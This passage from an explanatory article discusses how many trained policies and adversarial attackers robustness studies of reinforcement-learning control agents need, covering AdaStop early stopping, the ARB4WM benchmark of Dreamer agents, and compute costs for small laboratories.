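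CRAX includes no attackers, so it doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth. Gradient attacks would also slow the simulation, since every step needs extra passes through the policy's network. The simulator doesn't yet support every feature of ordinary MuJoCo, so labs that switch may have to retrain their baselines before making any comparisons.

### Stopping once a difference is clear

A power calculation of the kind Colas and colleagues describe fixes the number of policies in advance. If the true gap is larger than expected, some of those policies were unnecessary. Researchers could avoid training them by starting with a few, running a test, and training more only if the result isn't yet significant, but every test is another chance of a false positive. With five equally spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one is falsely significant is about 14%.

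*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) lets researchers check results repeatedly without this penalty. The researcher chooses the number of rounds and the number of policies to train per round, for example six rounds of five policies per method. After each round, a permutation test compares all the scores so far, with the allowed 5% false-positive rate split across the rounds. Training stops as soon as the difference is clear; otherwise, the experiment ends at 30 policies per method without a winner.

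The threshold in each round is strict. With two methods and six rounds of five policies per method, the first test can detect a difference only if all five policies from one method outscore all five from the other. Very small rounds waste effort because they allow too few ways to relabel the scores. With two rounds of two policies per method, the first test can never detect a difference.

Mathieu and colleagues tested the method on existing scores for two learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, on HalfCheetah. With up to five rounds of four policies per algorithm, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used about 12 policies per algorithm on average. Standard tests with a fixed sample needed 15 to reach 80%. The method therefore used about a fifth fewer policies on average, but the researcher must still have enough compute to train all 20 per algorithm if the result stays unclear.

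Stopping early saves more compute when the gap between two algorithms is large, and saves least when they are tied. In a comparison of SAC with three other algorithms on HalfCheetah, five policies per algorithm were enough to settle every comparison that involved SAC. On Hopper, ten were enough to separate SAC from two of its rivals, but SAC and PPO were still tied after all 30. An optional rule that also stops early when two methods look equal settled every comparison on the walker after ten policies each, but its theoretical guarantees are incomplete.

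For robustness experiments, the score would be each policy's worst-case return under a fixed search. In a comparison of two methods, stopping at 12 policies per method instead of 15 saves 120 CPU-hours if each policy takes 20 CPU-hours, and over 700 if each takes 122.

AdaStop handles one task at a time, and with small samples its guarantee covers whether two methods have the same distribution of scores, not the same mean. In one simulated test, the two methods had equal means, but one of them got very different scores in 10% of runs. The test found a difference up to 20% of the time, instead of 5%. A defence that occasionally fails outright could produce scores distributed this way, so a researcher who stops early should look at the individual scores before announcing which method is better on average.

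### Twenty tasks and an unknown number of policies

*ARB4WM* divides its effort differently. It tests four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a model of their environment from images and use it to plan, on 20 control tasks. Each agent faces random noise and five gradient attacks, in single-step and ten-step versions. Every result is an average over 20 evaluation seeds, numbered 20 to 39.

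That makes 17,600 attacked runs at each attack strength. None of the attackers needs training, so training the agents takes the most compute. The paper reports neither the number of training seeds nor the compute used. It apparently used one policy for each combination of agent and task, or 80 in all. Using 20 policies for each combination would require 1,600 training runs.

One policy per task is too few to support a claim about that task. The same 80 policies are better used to compare averages over tasks, because each agent's average then covers 20 separate training runs. For example, on the ten robot-manipulation tasks, the agent R2-Dreamer averaged 0.612 and Dreamer-InfoNCE averaged 0.590, on a scale where 1 means full performance at every attack strength. If the gap between the two varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average gap of 0.022 has a standard error of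 0.032 and could easily be chance. The actual standard deviation can be calculated from the scores for each task, without any new training.

The benchmark also saves compute by using fewer tasks for some questions, with eight for input filters and four for attack timing. A small subset can be enough to detect a large effect. On the four timing tasks, for example, R2-Dreamer scored 0.58 when the attacker altered every image and 0.94 when it altered every fourth image.

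Cutting the number of attacks would have been less safe. In 60 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, the most damaging of the five attacks was either the one that lowers the agent's estimate of its future reward or the one that makes its actions more random. Running only those two would have reduced the number of gradient attacks by 60% but missed the strongest attack in the other 20 combinations.

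### Whether strict standards exclude small laboratories

If journals and conferences required 20 policies per method and 2,328 attackers per policy, very few groups could publish on robustness. Patterson and colleagues note that computing power has become cheaper, but experiments have grown just as quickly, and their scale often conflicts with the need for statistical evidence. In a survey of papers from a major machine-learning conference in 2022, Mathieu and colleagues found 18 that used MuJoCo tasks. Eleven had three to five runs, and only three had more than ten.

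The usual reply is that narrower claims need less compute, and the cost formula supports this. Comparing two defences on one robot, with 20 policies each and 30 attackers per policy, takes 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 CPU-hours, about a tenth of what Andam and colleagues used per environment. A 64-core machine could finish in 13 hours. The experiment would reliably detect a gap of 0.9 standard deviations between the defences' scores under a search of 30 attackers per policy. It would have nearly seven times as many policies per method as theirs, but a far weaker search.

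Showing that a published defence can fail takes even less compute. It requires one released policy and one successful attacker, and 300 attempts take 180 CPU-hours. Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which show that something is possible, from studies that try to establish how an algorithm behaves in general. A small laboratory has enough compute for many demonstrations, and in this field a demonstrated failure is often more informative than another favourable average.

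The reply works less well for a laboratory that wants to show its new defence is the most robust available. Showing this requires comparisons with rival defences, several tasks and a deep search, which take a lot of compute however the budget is divided. Sharing results would help more than dividing the budget well. If earlier groups released their trained policies and every score, a newcomer could run one method instead of six, which would take 1,382 CPU-hours instead of 8,292 at Andam and colleagues' level of effort. Their software already saves each policy together with the settings and the return of every attacked episode, and AdaStop can reuse published scores. The newcomer would still have to run the same attacks with the same code on the same version of the simulator.

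A fixed minimum number of seeds or attackers would therefore be a poor rule. It would block small experiments that support modest claims, and a large laboratory could meet it and still claim too much. Asking whether the number of policies and the depth of the search support the claim is fairer to small groups that work with simulated robots. It doesn't help much where a single training run already takes most of the budget, as with large language models or agents that learn from images. In those cases, a small laboratory may be unable to support even the modest claim that one training method beats another.
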